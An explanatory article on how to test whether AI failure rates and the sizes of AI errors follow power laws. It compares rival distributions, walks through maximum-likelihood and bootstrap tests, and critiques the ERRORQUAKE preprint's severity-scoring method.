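# When to believe that AI failure rates follow a power law

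## What does it mean to say that a failure rate follows a power law?

Two quantities follow a power law when multiplying one by ten always multiplies or divides the other by the same number, whatever the starting value. A falling power law has the formula y = a·x^(−b), where a sets the overall level and b sets how fast y falls. If b = 1, multiplying x by ten cuts y to a tenth, but if b = 0.5, the same cut takes a hundred times the x. Scientists have reported power laws for the sizes of cities, earthquakes and power cuts, and in recent years AI researchers have reported them for the mistakes of language models. Typically they plot errors against a quantity such as the number of attempts a model gets, and the points fall close to a straight line on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic.

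A power law plots as a straight line on log-log axes, so testers can measure failures where they are common and extend the line to estimate how rare they should be at a scale nobody has tried. That works only if the relation is a power law, and several other families of curve look much the same over the range people usually measure.

### The rival families

An exponential, y = A·e^(−λx), falls by the same factor each time x grows by a fixed amount, while a power law falls by the same factor each time x grows by a fixed ratio. Under a power law with exponent 1, going from 10 attempts to 20 halves the failure rate, but going from 1,000 to 1,010 cuts it by only about 1%. Under an exponential, those ten extra attempts cut it by the same factor in both places. If a process that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next unit of time, the share of processes still running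 falls exponentially. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard rate, and according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the exponential is the only distribution with a constant hazard rate.

The Weibull, or stretched exponential, adds a shape parameter κ to the exponential: y = exp(−(x/s)^κ). It reduces to the exponential when κ = 1. The decay slows as x grows if κ is below 1, and speeds up if κ is above 1. Engineers have reason to expect a Weibull when a part breaks at the worst of many similar flaws.

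A variable has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. Its density is proportional to (1/x)·exp(−(ln x − μ)²/2σ²), and it tends to appear when damage builds up through many small random shocks, each proportional to the damage already there. On a log-log plot, this density is a downward-opening parabola. When σ is large, the parabola is so wide that part of it looks like a straight line, which makes the lognormal the hardest alternative to distinguish from a power law.

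Each family becomes a straight line when plotted on the right axes. In the table, Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and for the lognormal, y is the share of values above x.

| Family | Formula for y | Straight line when one plots | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | a·x^(−b) | log y against log x | −b |
| Exponential | A·e^(−λx) | ln y against x | −λ |
| Weibull | exp(−(x/s)^κ) | ln(−ln y) against ln x | κ |
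| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ) | Φ⁻¹(y) against ln x | −1/σ |

Statistical software can draw any of these plots; NIST's *Weibull Plot*, for instance, describes the special scales on which Weibull data form a straight line. But data can also look straight on the wrong plot. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples appeared roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They call straightness a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for a power law. The term "heavy tail" is even less specific, since it covers any distribution whose tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential, including power laws, lognormals and Weibulls with κ below 1.

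### A curve or a distribution

"Failures follow a power law" can mean two quite different things.

One is a claim about a curve. An experimenter sets x to several values, measures the failure rate at each, and finds that the rate falls along a·x^(−b). Here x is a dial: attempts, computing power, hours of testing. The other is a claim about a distribution. An investigator collects failures, measures how big each one is, and finds that the density of sizes is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum size x_min. Nobody sets x in this case, because it is a property of the failure itself. The share of failures at least as large as x is then (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)). With α = 2.5, about 3% of failures are more than ten times the minimum size and 0.1% are more than a hundred times. (The slope is α on a plot of the density and α − 1 on a plot of the share above x, so an exponent means little until its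 author says which plot it came from.)

Averages describe distributions like this poorly. Clauset and colleagues give the example of American cities, towns and villages, whose average population in the 2000 census was 8,226, although a large share of Americans live in places several orders of magnitude larger.

Neither claim implies the other. A model's error rate could fall along a power law as its developers add computing power while the sizes of its errors follow some other distribution, and a model whose error rate never changes could still have a heavy tail of very large errors. Developers therefore can't infer the worst cases from the curve alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that a model whose average performance improves smoothly may still fail catastrophically on rare safety-critical cases.

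Most of the best-known AI claims concern curves. For example, Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a model attempts problems repeatedly, the negative logarithm of pass@k falls as a power law in k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. When it is near 1, its negative logarithm is almost exactly the failure rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the finding in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

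The evaluation organisation METR plots an agent's success rate against the time t that a human needs for the task. It fits a curve that Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For tasks much longer than h, this curve is nearly a power law. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed an exponential curve instead, with a constant hazard rate.

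In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, the score that training reduces, falls as a power law in the model's size, training data and computing power. The only claim in the group about a distribution concerns the severity of mistakes. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored language models' factual errors from 0 to 4 and described the distribution of scores as heavy-tailed.

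Whether a relation is a power law depends on the scale of x, as Wang's formula shows. He borrows the Gutenberg–Richter relation from seismology, log₁₀ N = a − b·m, where N is the number of events of magnitude m or more. The formula takes the logarithm of N but not of m, so N is exponential in m. Seismologists can still call this a power law because magnitude is itself logarithmic, which makes N a power law in the energy released. A rubric's severity score is not based on a physical quantity like energy. The same relation is a power law in actual harm only if each extra point multiplies the harm by a constant, which a rubric does not guarantee.

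If error falls as a power law in compute, and compute grows exponentially over time, then error falls exponentially over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) contains this derivation. For example, with an exponent of 0.1 and compute growing tenfold a year, error shrinks by about a fifth each year. Both descriptions are true of the same system, so a claim that error follows a power law is incomplete unless it names the variable, such as compute or time.

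### Two points and four forecasts

Suppose testers measure a failure rate of 10% at x = 10 and 1% at x = 100. All four curves below pass through both points.

| x | Power law | Slightly curved log-log line | Weibull | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% | one in a trillion |
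| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0006% | one in 100 million | effectively zero |

The power law here is y = 1/x. The exponential falls by a factor of ten for every 90 units of x, so between x = 100 and x = 1,000 it falls tenfold ten times, from 1% to one in a trillion. Each time x grows tenfold, the Weibull failure rate becomes the square of its previous value.

The curved line is the one to worry about, because few people would notice its bend by eye. Its formula is log₁₀ y = −u − 0.2(u−1)(u−2), where u is log₁₀ x. The last term is zero at both measured points and bends the line slightly into a parabola, the shape a lognormal density has on a log-log plot. The line's steepness on that plot rises from 0.8 at x = 10 to 1.2 at x = 100. At x = 1,000 it gives less than half the power law's failure rate, and at 10,000 about a sixteenth.

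A few hundred more trials at x = 30 would distinguish the exponential's 6.0% failure rate from the power law's 3.3%, but distinguishing the curved line's 3.7% from 3.3% would take something like 8,000. Testing at larger x helps only so much because failures become scarce. At x = 1,000, 10,000 trials should produce about ten failures under the power law and four under the curved line. NIST's handbook calls this the paradox of reliability analysis. The precision of an estimate depends on how many failures testers observe, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail.

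The rival curves agree where data are plentiful and diverge where someone needs a forecast. Clauset and colleagues note that curves that can't be distinguished using the available data may lead to enormously different conclusions about how often great earthquakes and meteor impacts occur. NIST similarly warns engineers that a lognormal and a Weibull may fit a small set of failures equally well, yet give failure rates that differ by orders of magnitude far from the test conditions. For AI agents, Ord notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a Weibull and METR's curve fit the same results about equally well, but the task length at which agents should succeed 99% of the time is twenty times shorter under the Weibull.

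### What a safety decision has riding on it

If a regulator will accept one failure in 100,000, the same two measurements imply that the developer reaches that standard at x = 370 under the exponential, about 2,100 under the Weibull, about 7,900 on the curved line, and 100,000 under the power law. If x is days of work or dollars of computing, the project could be feasible under one family and not under another.

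In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted the average time between failures of prototypes against total test time, for products whose engineers were fixing each fault as it appeared. The points tended to follow a straight line on log-log paper. Duane's claim is about a curve, in which the failure rate falls as a power law in test time. NIST recommends trying an exponential model when the points visibly bend away from a straight line.

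Under the exponential model, the expected total number of failures levels off at a limit, so a team that has seen nearly that many failures can reasonably think about stopping. Under the power law, the expected total keeps growing for as long as the test goes on. In a NIST example, a 1,500-hour test produced 8 failures and ended with an estimated 333 hours between failures, on a line with slope 0.437. If that line continued, with engineers still fixing faults at the same pace, a tenfold increase in the time between failures would take about 194 times as much testing, or some 290,000 hours, which is 33 years on one machine.

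The difference also matters for repeated attempts. If a user can check the answers and keep a good one, a modest number of retries is enough when the failure rate falls exponentially, but under a power law some failures persist even after many retries. The exponential is worse when an attacker keeps rephrasing a harmful request until a model complies, because the attacker's failures are the refusals the defender wants. In the example, if x is the number of times the attacker tries, then after a thousand tries one request in a thousand is still refused under the power law and essentially none under the exponential.

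Even if failure rates do follow a power law in computing power, reducing them may be impractical, because cutting y tenfold takes 10^(1/b) times the resources. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, a standard method of computing by random sampling. Monte Carlo has an exponent of 1/2, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes a hundred times the work. For language models they use an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, and the same gain takes ten billion times the resources. They conclude that scaling cannot make these models reliable enough for science.

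The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion needs two further assumptions. The exponent describes loss, which Coveney and Succi themselves say is not equivalent to error. A slightly wrong guess at the next word is often harmless, and pushing loss too low can make a model worse. The calculation also holds the training method fixed, but a better algorithm can lower a, and with it the whole curve, without changing b.

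## How do you test whether the sizes of failures follow a power law?

Given a list of failures and their measured sizes, an investigator can test for a power law with the procedure set out by Clauset and colleagues, which much of the later literature either follows or disputes. The investigator estimates the exponent and the size at which the power law begins, tests whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, and then checks whether another family of distributions fits better. The procedure works only for distributions, so a claim that a curve follows a power law needs other tests.

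### Why a fitted line misleads

People usually begin by plotting a histogram of failure sizes on log-log axes and fitting a line to it by least squares. They use the slope of the line to estimate the exponent. Pareto studied the distribution of wealth this way at the end of the nineteenth century.

In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen drew 10,000 values from a power law with exponent 2.5, fitted a line to the log-log histogram, and repeated this 50 times. The average estimate was 1.59. Using wider bins for larger values, a common remedy, raised it only to 1.78. Forecasting with an exponent of 1.59 instead of 2.5 raises the predicted share of failures more than ten times the minimum size from about 3% to about 26%.

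The bias comes from the tail, where most bins hold one failure or none. Empty bins can't be plotted because zero has no logarithm, and the bins with a single failure form a flat row that makes the fitted line too shallow. When Goldstein and colleagues fitted only the first five points, which hold most of the data, the bias disappeared, but the estimates scattered more than twice as widely as those from maximum likelihood.

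Regression software doesn't warn you about these problems. In a similar trial by Clauset and colleagues, fitting a line to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.39 with a stated error of 0.05, when the true value was 2.5. A high r², the share of variance that the line explains, isn't good evidence of a power law either, because data from a lognormal can score almost as well.

Some researchers plot the share of failures above each size instead, which smooths out the noise. Regression on this plot did much better in the same trial, with estimates between 2.37 and 2.57. But neighbouring points count mostly the same failures, so they aren't independent, and the error that regression reports is still far too small. Others rank the failures from largest to smallest and plot size against rank. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2019) shows that for whole-number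 data, a power law in the distribution of sizes is not exactly a power law in the ranks, and vice versa. Its simulations recovered the exponent from the distribution of sizes but not from the ranks, even when the power law had been built into the ranks.

### Estimating the exponent and the start of the tail

Maximum likelihood needs no bins. Under a power law, a failure of size x has probability density ((α−1)/x_min)·(x/x_min)^(−α). Multiplying the densities of all n failures and taking the logarithm gives

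n·ln(α−1) − n·ln x_min − α·Σ ln(x/x_min).

The best estimate of α is the value that makes this as large as possible. At that point the derivative is zero, which means n/(α−1) = Σ ln(x/x_min), and therefore

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x/x_min), with a standard error of about (α−1)/√n.

So the estimate depends only on the average of ln(x/x_min), where x is the size of a failure and x_min is the minimum size. If that average is two thirds across 100 failures, then α is 2.5 and its error is 0.15. It takes 400 failures to halve that error. In Goldstein and colleagues' trials, maximum likelihood gave an average α of 2.50, with a spread of 0.017.

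The formula assumes that sizes are continuous. For whole numbers, such as death counts, Clauset and colleagues replace x_min with x_min − ½, which gives results accurate to about 1% when x_min is at least 6. The correction is large when x_min is small. When they applied the continuous formula to whole numbers starting at 1, with a true exponent of 2.5, they got an estimate of 4.46.

Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so you also have to choose x_min, the size above which you fit the power law. Setting it too low biases α by including failures that follow some other pattern, and setting it too high throws away good data. Clauset and colleagues try different values of x_min, fit α to the failures above each one, and compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative share of failures in the data and the share that the fitted power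 law predicts. They keep the x_min with the smallest distance.

The method worked well when the tail held about 1,000 observations or more, even on test data designed to make the starting point hard to find. This step often leaves only a small part of a real data set. The tail held only 580 of 19,447 American cities and towns, and only 547 of 9,101 terrorist attacks.

### Could a power law have produced the data?

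The formula returns an exponent for any data, including data that look nothing like a power law. The investigator therefore then checks whether the gap between the data and the fitted power law is larger than chance would produce. Even a sample from a true power law never fits perfectly, so the investigator simulates many such samples, a method called a bootstrap, to see how large a gap is normal.

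Say there are 10,000 failures, of which 600 are above x_min. Each synthetic data set also has 10,000 values. Each value has a 6% chance of being drawn from the fitted power law, and otherwise it is the size of a real failure below x_min, picked at random. A new power law is then fitted to the synthetic set, including a new x_min, and the new gap is recorded. The p-value is the share of synthetic sets with a larger gap than the real data. About 2,500 synthetic sets are enough to get the p-value right to two decimal places.

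Refitting the power law to every synthetic set matters because a model fitted to the data is always closer to them than one fixed in advance. Standard tables assume a model fixed in advance, so comparing the real gap with them makes the power law look better than it should. Goldstein and colleagues identified this mistake in earlier work on power laws and published corrected tables.

Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. In most of science a low p-value supports the researcher's hypothesis, but here it counts against the power law, because the power law is the hypothesis being tested. A high p-value may only mean that there are too few data to reject it. When Clauset and colleagues tested samples of 100 values from a lognormal and from an exponential distribution, the average p-value was above 0.1 for both, so the test would typically have failed to reject a false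 power law.

### Comparing the power law with its rivals

Passing that test means only that a power law is possible. To compare it with a rival distribution, you fit the rival by maximum likelihood to the same failures above x_min. For each failure, you take the logarithm of its density under the power law and subtract the logarithm of its density under the rival. The sum of these differences, R, is positive if the power law makes the data more probable and negative if the rival does.

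R also varies by chance. Clauset and colleagues estimate this variation from how much the individual differences scatter, using a method by the economist Quang Vuong. If R is small compared with the variation, the likelihood ratio test is inconclusive. In trials with synthetic power laws and lognormals, the sign of R alone often favored the wrong family at moderate sample sizes. When Clauset and colleagues counted only results with p below 0.05, wrong conclusions fell to a few in a thousand.

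The usual alternatives to a power law are the exponential, the lognormal, the stretched exponential and the truncated power law. The truncated power law has density proportional to x^(−α)·e^(−λx), so it follows a power law at first and then falls off exponentially. A pure power law is the special case λ = 0, so the truncated version always fits at least as well, and the test is whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

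The stretched exponential is hard to distinguish from a power law for a related reason. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (Sornette, 2007) shows that it approaches a power law as its shape parameter κ shrinks towards zero and its scale shrinks with it, so it can match one arbitrarily closely over any finite range.

### What became of the 24 data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seven failed the first test: earthquakes, forest fires, personal wealth, web downloads, web links, website visits and the metabolic network of a bacterium. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but most of those were also consistent with another distribution. For almost a dozen of the 24, a truncated power law fit clearly better than a pure one.

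The table shows eight of the sets. The p-value comes from the bootstrap, and the last column gives the result of the likelihood ratio test against the lognormal.

| Data | Values | In the tail | p-value | Power law or lognormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US blackouts, by customers affected | 211 | 59 | 0.62 | undecided |
| Terrorist attacks, by deaths | 9,101 | 547 | 0.68 | undecided |
| US cities, by population | 19,447 | 580 | 0.76 | undecided |
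| Words in *Moby Dick*, by frequency | 18,855 | 2,958 | 0.49 | undecided |
| Californian earthquakes, by ground motion | 19,302 | 11,697 | 0.00 | lognormal |
| Websites, by number of links | 241 million | 28,986 | 0.00 | lognormal |
| Websites, by visits | 119,724 | 50,981 | 0.00 | lognormal |
| Phone customers, by calls received | 51 million | 102,592 | 0.63 | lognormal |

Clauset and colleagues rated the support for a pure power law as "good" only for the word frequencies. Even there, their test could not distinguish the power law from the lognormal (p = 0.69).

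The outcome depends heavily on sample size. Only four of the 24 data sets had more than 10,000 values in the tail, and the lognormal fitted significantly better in all four. Among the other 20, the difference was significant for only two and borderline for a third. The lognormal fitted better for forest fires and the power law for web downloads, although the power law had already failed the bootstrap test for the downloads.

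Comparisons between a power law and a lognormal often end undecided because telling them apart can take thousands of failures. Suppose the sizes follow a lognormal whose slope on a log-log plot is 2.0 at x_min and has steepened to only 2.3 at a hundred times that size. By a rough calculation, each failure adds, on average, about 0.001 to the lognormal's log-likelihood advantage over the closest power law. This advantage grows in proportion to n, the number of failures in the tail, while the chance variation grows in proportion to √n, so the advantage eventually outgrows the chance variation. But the tail needs more than 5,000 failures before the test has even odds of reaching p < 0.1. With 500, the test would usually be inconclusive.

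When the data don't clearly favour one family of distributions over another, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a mechanism that would make one more likely. They also point out that some decisions don't depend on which family is correct. For example, a network engineer planning capacity may only need to know that file sizes have a heavy tail.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

A network is scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported this pattern in three real networks. They attributed it to the way networks grow, with new nodes more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. For the next two decades, network scientists treated the pattern as close to universal.

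Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, ran the procedure on 927 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% showed the strongest evidence of a power law, and 52% showed the weakest. In the published version, Broido and Clauset (2019) add that a lognormal fits most networks as well as a power law or better.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object that the test requires an exact power law, which real networks rarely follow because many processes and much noise shape them. They would accept any distribution in which the share of nodes with more than k links is ℓ(k)·k^(−(α−1)), where ℓ is a function that changes more and more slowly as k grows, such as log k. Such a distribution can have any shape at small k and approaches a power law only in the far tail.

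Their best example is Barabási and Albert's model. Mathematicians have proved that it produces a power-law tail, but its exact distribution isn't a pure power law, and the software that Broido and Clauset used estimates its exponent poorly. Voitalov and colleagues instead use three estimators from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that insurers and engineers use to forecast rare events. They applied these to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each and classified 49% of the undirected ones (those whose links have no direction) as power laws.

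Part of the objection doesn't apply to the procedure, which ignores everything below x_min and so never required a power law over the whole range. Clauset and colleagues had also tested it on the distribution C·(x+k)^(−α), which approaches a power law without ever reaching one, and the estimated exponent still converged to the right value as the sample grew. Broido and Clauset also sorted their evidence into several grades. The loosest requires only that, in at least half of the graphs from a data set, no rival fits better than the power law. A network could earn this grade even if the power law fit poorly.

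With enough data, the bootstrap test will reject a power law for any distribution that deviates even slightly from a pure one, even if its far tail is a power law for all practical purposes.

But Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether data meet their looser definition. However large a finite sample is, some distributions that meet the definition will look nothing like power laws, while others will look exactly like power laws without meeting it. They can assume that the tail is a power law and estimate its exponent, but they can't check the assumption. They also acknowledge that their cutoff between power-law and "hardly power-law" networks, an exponent of 5, is arbitrary. Broido and Clauset's two strongest grades require an exponent between 2 and 3, so some of the disagreement is about where to set the cutoff.

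*Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019), a commentary published on the same day as Broido and Clauset's paper, argues that better terminology would remove much of the controversy. That seems right for network theory, where theorists often want to know what happens as a network grows without limit, but better terminology helps much less with failures. A safety engineer wants to know how often a failure a hundred times larger than any so far will happen, and the looser definition allows any shape out to that size and beyond. For a forecast over a finite range, the relevant question, which Clauset and colleagues ask, is whether a power law describes the sizes people will actually meet better than other distributions do.

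### What the earthquake law says

The Gutenberg–Richter relation is exponential in an earthquake's magnitude and a power law only in its energy. Each extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy (10^1.5) and, when b = 1, a tenth as many earthquakes. If the energy E is proportional to 10^(1.5·m), then the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m is proportional to E^(−b/1.5), which is a power law with exponent 2/3 when b = 1. The estimators also match, because the logarithm of a power-law quantity has an exponential distribution. Seismologists estimate b as 0.434 divided by the average amount by which magnitudes exceed the cutoff, which is the maximum-likelihood formula for α with the logarithm already taken.

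Clauset and colleagues rejected a pure power law for Californian earthquakes, and found the pattern plausible only with an exponential cut-off in the extreme tail. Reading the plots by eye has also misled experts. Sornette recounts that researchers saw a break in the Californian data at magnitude 6.4 and explained it by the thickness of the Earth's crust. The break was a chance fluctuation, and the power law seems to hold in California up to about magnitude 7.5.

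### Applying the test to AI errors

ERRORQUAKE, a June 2026 preprint by Wang, applies the earthquake relation to language models. Wang asked 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 10,000 questions each. Other language models scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a major fabrication, such as an invented court case. The scale has steps of half a point, so an error can have only eight possible scores.

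Wang fitted five families of distributions to each model's errors and compared them by BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The stretched exponential scored best for 13 models, the truncated power law for 4 and the exponential for 4. Neither the pure power law nor the lognormal scored best for any model.

These counts don't settle whether large harms from AI follow a power law, because the scores are a poor stand-in for harm. Sornette's rule of thumb is that a power law is meaningful only if it holds over a factor of 100 to 1,000 on both axes, and the scores run from 0.5 to 4, a factor of eight. Coarse scales can also distort the results. *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (Blenn and Van Mieghem, 2015) took the times between events on a social news site, which were close to lognormal, and rounded them to minutes and then to hours. The coarser the rounding,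 the more plausible a power law looked under Clauset and colleagues' test. When Wang merged his nine levels into seven, the new ranking of models by tail slope had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original ranking. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16.

The scale also stops at 4, however severe the harm, whereas an earthquake can release more energy than any before it. An invented court case that wastes an afternoon would get the same score as one that sends an innocent person to prison. Wang acknowledges that scores on such a scale can't have a heavy tail in the usual sense, and uses the term to mean that the frequency of errors falls more slowly than an exponential as scores rise.

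Wang's counts suggest the opposite, a tail that falls faster than an exponential. For DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the larger models, about 587,000 answers per million contain some error. Of those, 26% score at least 1.5. Of the answers scoring at least 1.5, 7% score at least 2.5, and of those, 5% score at least 3.5, though the last share is based on only two errors. These shares would be constant under an exponential and would rise under a heavy tail. Wang counts a model as heavy-tailed if some other family fits better than the exponential, but this criterion doesn't distinguish heavier tails from lighter ones, since a stretched exponential with κ above 1 falls faster than an exponential.

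The ceiling also distorts the estimates of b, because the seismologists' formula assumes that magnitudes have no upper limit. Suppose a model's worst errors were spread evenly over the scores 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. Wang's version of the formula, with a cutoff at 3.0, would give b = 0.58. That value implies that errors become half as common with every half point, even though in this example they are equally common up to the top of the scale.

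A slope from a high cutoff therefore means something different from a slope from a low one, and Wang's method picks a different cutoff for each model. His main result is that models with nearly the same error rate can have very different tails, which he found for 85 of 210 pairs. In his leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of questions wrongly, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a slope of b = 0.655 and Ministral-14B had b = 1.122. The lower slope should mean that a larger share of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors are severe.

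But in Wang's full results table, the DeepSeek slope covers all of that model's errors, while the Ministral slope covers only errors scoring 2.5 or more. He estimates that, per million questions, the two models make almost the same number of errors scoring at least 3.0 (4,261 and 4,260), but Ministral-14B, the supposedly safer model, makes more errors scoring at least 2.5 (18,291 against 11,028).

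The choice of cutoff matters even more for Wang's claim that larger models have heavier tails. Among 14 models that use all their parameters for every word, the correlation between size and b was −0.56, so larger models had shallower slopes. With the same cutoff for every model, the correlation was +0.84 at a cutoff of 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5, so larger models had steeper slopes. Wang's explanation for the heavier tails is that larger models make fewer small slips but a greater share of their errors are fabrications.

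Small models may also get steep slopes partly because his method often measured them above a higher cutoff. In his tables, the slope above 1.5 is steeper than the slope above 0.5 for all 14 models, so higher cutoffs tend to produce steeper slopes. His method chose the highest cutoff, 3.0, for six models, five of which have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Scores from human raters gave a stronger correlation, −0.86 across 11 models, but those slopes have the same weakness if he chose their cutoffs by the same rule.

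Wang also tested whether mild errors can be used to forecast severe ones, with criteria he set in advance. He fitted b to errors on the easiest questions and extrapolated to the number of errors scoring at least 3.0 on the hardest. His target was to come within a factor of 1.5 for at least 65% of models, but he did so for only 4 of 21, and the forecast was too low for 17. The forecasts ranked the models somewhat better than chance, with a correlation of 0.44 against a target of 0.75.

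This forecast failed because the new questions were harder. The average slopes were almost the same, 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, but the harder questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Even a correct distribution for the easy questions would not have prevented the failure, so the failure is limited evidence about the shape of the tail.

The scores are unreliable in the tail, where they matter most. Two AI judges agreed only weakly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a pilot with 100 answers, a human expert agreed with fewer than one in five of the judges' scores of 2.5 or more. Three human raters agreed more closely on 519 answers, with a correlation of 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of three. The judges found only a few dozen errors of 2.5 or more among thousands of answers from a typical model, so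 a few wrong scores can change the tail.

ERRORQUAKE is a single preprint by one independent researcher, and it covers modest open-weight models and no frontier systems. But Wang set his criteria beforehand, reported that four of his eight checks failed, and released his data, so his claims are easy to examine. The finding that no model fits a pure power law deserves some trust, because a scale with a maximum makes any other result unlikely. The claims about which models have heavier tails deserve much less trust.

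A better test would need a measure of harm without a ceiling for each recorded incident, such as money lost, people affected or hours of disruption. Of the 24 data sets, the terrorism data come closest to this, since deaths have no practical upper limit. Nearly four decades of records included 547 attacks in the tail, still too few to tell a power law from a lognormal.

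## How do you test whether a failure rate falls along a power law?

A curve needs different tests from a distribution because the experimenter chooses x, and the data are counts of failures and trials at each setting. If an analyst put the x of every failure into the formula for α, the estimate would depend on how many trials the testers ran at each setting. Running twice as many trials at x = 10 would double the failures there and make the tail look steeper, even though the system hadn't changed.

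The analyst fits a function to the failure rate and compares it with other functions. Much of the experience with this method comes from reliability engineering and research on learning curves, which plot a program's error against the amount of data it was trained on.

### Fitting the counts

The usual shortcut is to divide failures by trials at each setting, take logarithms and fit a straight line by least squares. This treats every point as equally reliable, but the logarithm of a rate based on k failures has a standard error of about 1/√k. The standard error is therefore about 5% of the rate with 400 failures and about 50% with 4.

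Settings with no failures are a worse problem, because analysts have to drop them, like empty bins in a histogram. Suppose the true failure rate at x = 1,000 is 0.1% and testers run 1,000 trials there. They will see no failures 37% of the time. If they plot the point only when they see a failure, the plotted rate will average 0.16%, and the line will seem to flatten where it doesn't.

Kadie (1995), in *Seer*, a thesis on predicting how accurate a learning program will become, argued that ordinary linear regression is inappropriate for such data and fitted curves by maximum likelihood instead. For failure counts, the natural likelihood is binomial. If each trial at setting x fails with probability p(x), then k failures in n trials contribute

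k·ln p(x) + (n − k)·ln(1 − p(x))

to the log-likelihood. The analyst adds up the contributions from all settings and picks the parameters that make the total largest. A setting with no failures contributes n·ln(1 − p(x)), which penalises any curve that predicts many failures there.

In the opening example, the failure rate was 10% at x = 10 and 1% at x = 100. Suppose testers then run 300 trials at x = 30 and see 11 failures. The power law predicts a rate of 3.3%, or 10 failures, and the exponential predicts 6.0%, or 18 failures. Putting these rates into the formula gives a difference of 1.6, which means the result is about five times as probable under the power law as under the exponential.

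*Delegated Classification* (2023), a paper on outsourced machine learning, models the number of correct test answers as binomial, with an error rate of βn^(−γ), where n is the number of training examples. Fitting this model to one set of learning-curve data gave β = 1.89 and γ = 0.33. With these values, the error rate would exceed 100% for fewer than seven examples, so the power law can hold only when n is large enough.

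A curve can avoid this if the odds, rather than the rate, follow a power law. One of the models of human memory in Navarro and colleagues (2004) has this form, with the chance of remembering something after time t equal to a/(a + t^b). METR's curve for AI agents has the same form.

The binomial formula also assumes that trials are independent. If a model attempts each of 100 problems 50 times, and some problems are easy and others nearly impossible, the 5,000 results carry much less information than results from 5,000 separate problems would. Resampling whole problems instead of single attempts gives more accurate error bars.

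### Floors and offsets

A more realistic formula for a falling failure rate is

y = c + a·(x + x₀)^(−b).

Here c is a floor, the part of the failure rate that never goes away. One common cause is a test whose answer key is wrong for some questions. The offset x₀ stands for experience the system gained before measurement began. When c and x₀ are both 0, the formula is the ordinary power law. The exponential can also have a floor and an offset, but the offset only changes the constant A.

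Leaving out the floor can make an exponential look like a power law. Suppose the failure rate is 2% + 30%·e^(−x/20), which falls exponentially towards a floor of 2%. At x = 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 the rates are 20.2%, 13.0%, 6.1%, 2.5% and 2.0%. Without a floor, a power law fits these points much better than an exponential does. With 1,000 trials at each setting, a test of fit would decisively reject the exponential and would often fail to reject the power law. The power law would forecast a failure rate below 0.4% at x = 1,000, where the true rate is 2%.

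Leaving out the offset can have the opposite effect. In the table, the true rate is 20/(x + 100), a power law with exponent 1 in which the first 100 units of experience were not recorded. The analyst fits the two competing curves without an offset, making each pass through the rates at x = 10 and x = 100.

| x | True rate | Power law without offset | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
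| 20 | 16.7% | 15.2% | 17.0% |
| 50 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.5% | 0.03% |

The exponential is closer at both points in between, so it fits better, but its forecast for x = 1,000 is about 70 times too low.

The floor can be a large part of the error in real data. In one of Kadie's examples, the fitted model predicted 78.8% accuracy from 218 training examples, very close to what the program actually reached. The same model put the highest accuracy achievable with unlimited data at 86.2%, so about two thirds of the error at 218 examples was a floor that more data would not remove.

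*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that studies often find a good fit for the power law with a floor, which learning-curve researchers tend to call an offset. Frey and Fisher found that a power law without a floor still fitted best for decision trees on 12 of 14 data sets. The review also covers three studies with evidence against the power law and describes two of them as strong. In an experiment with neural networks on four synthetic problems, the learning curves were exponential for the two problems with binary features, while a power law fitted best for the two with real-valued features.

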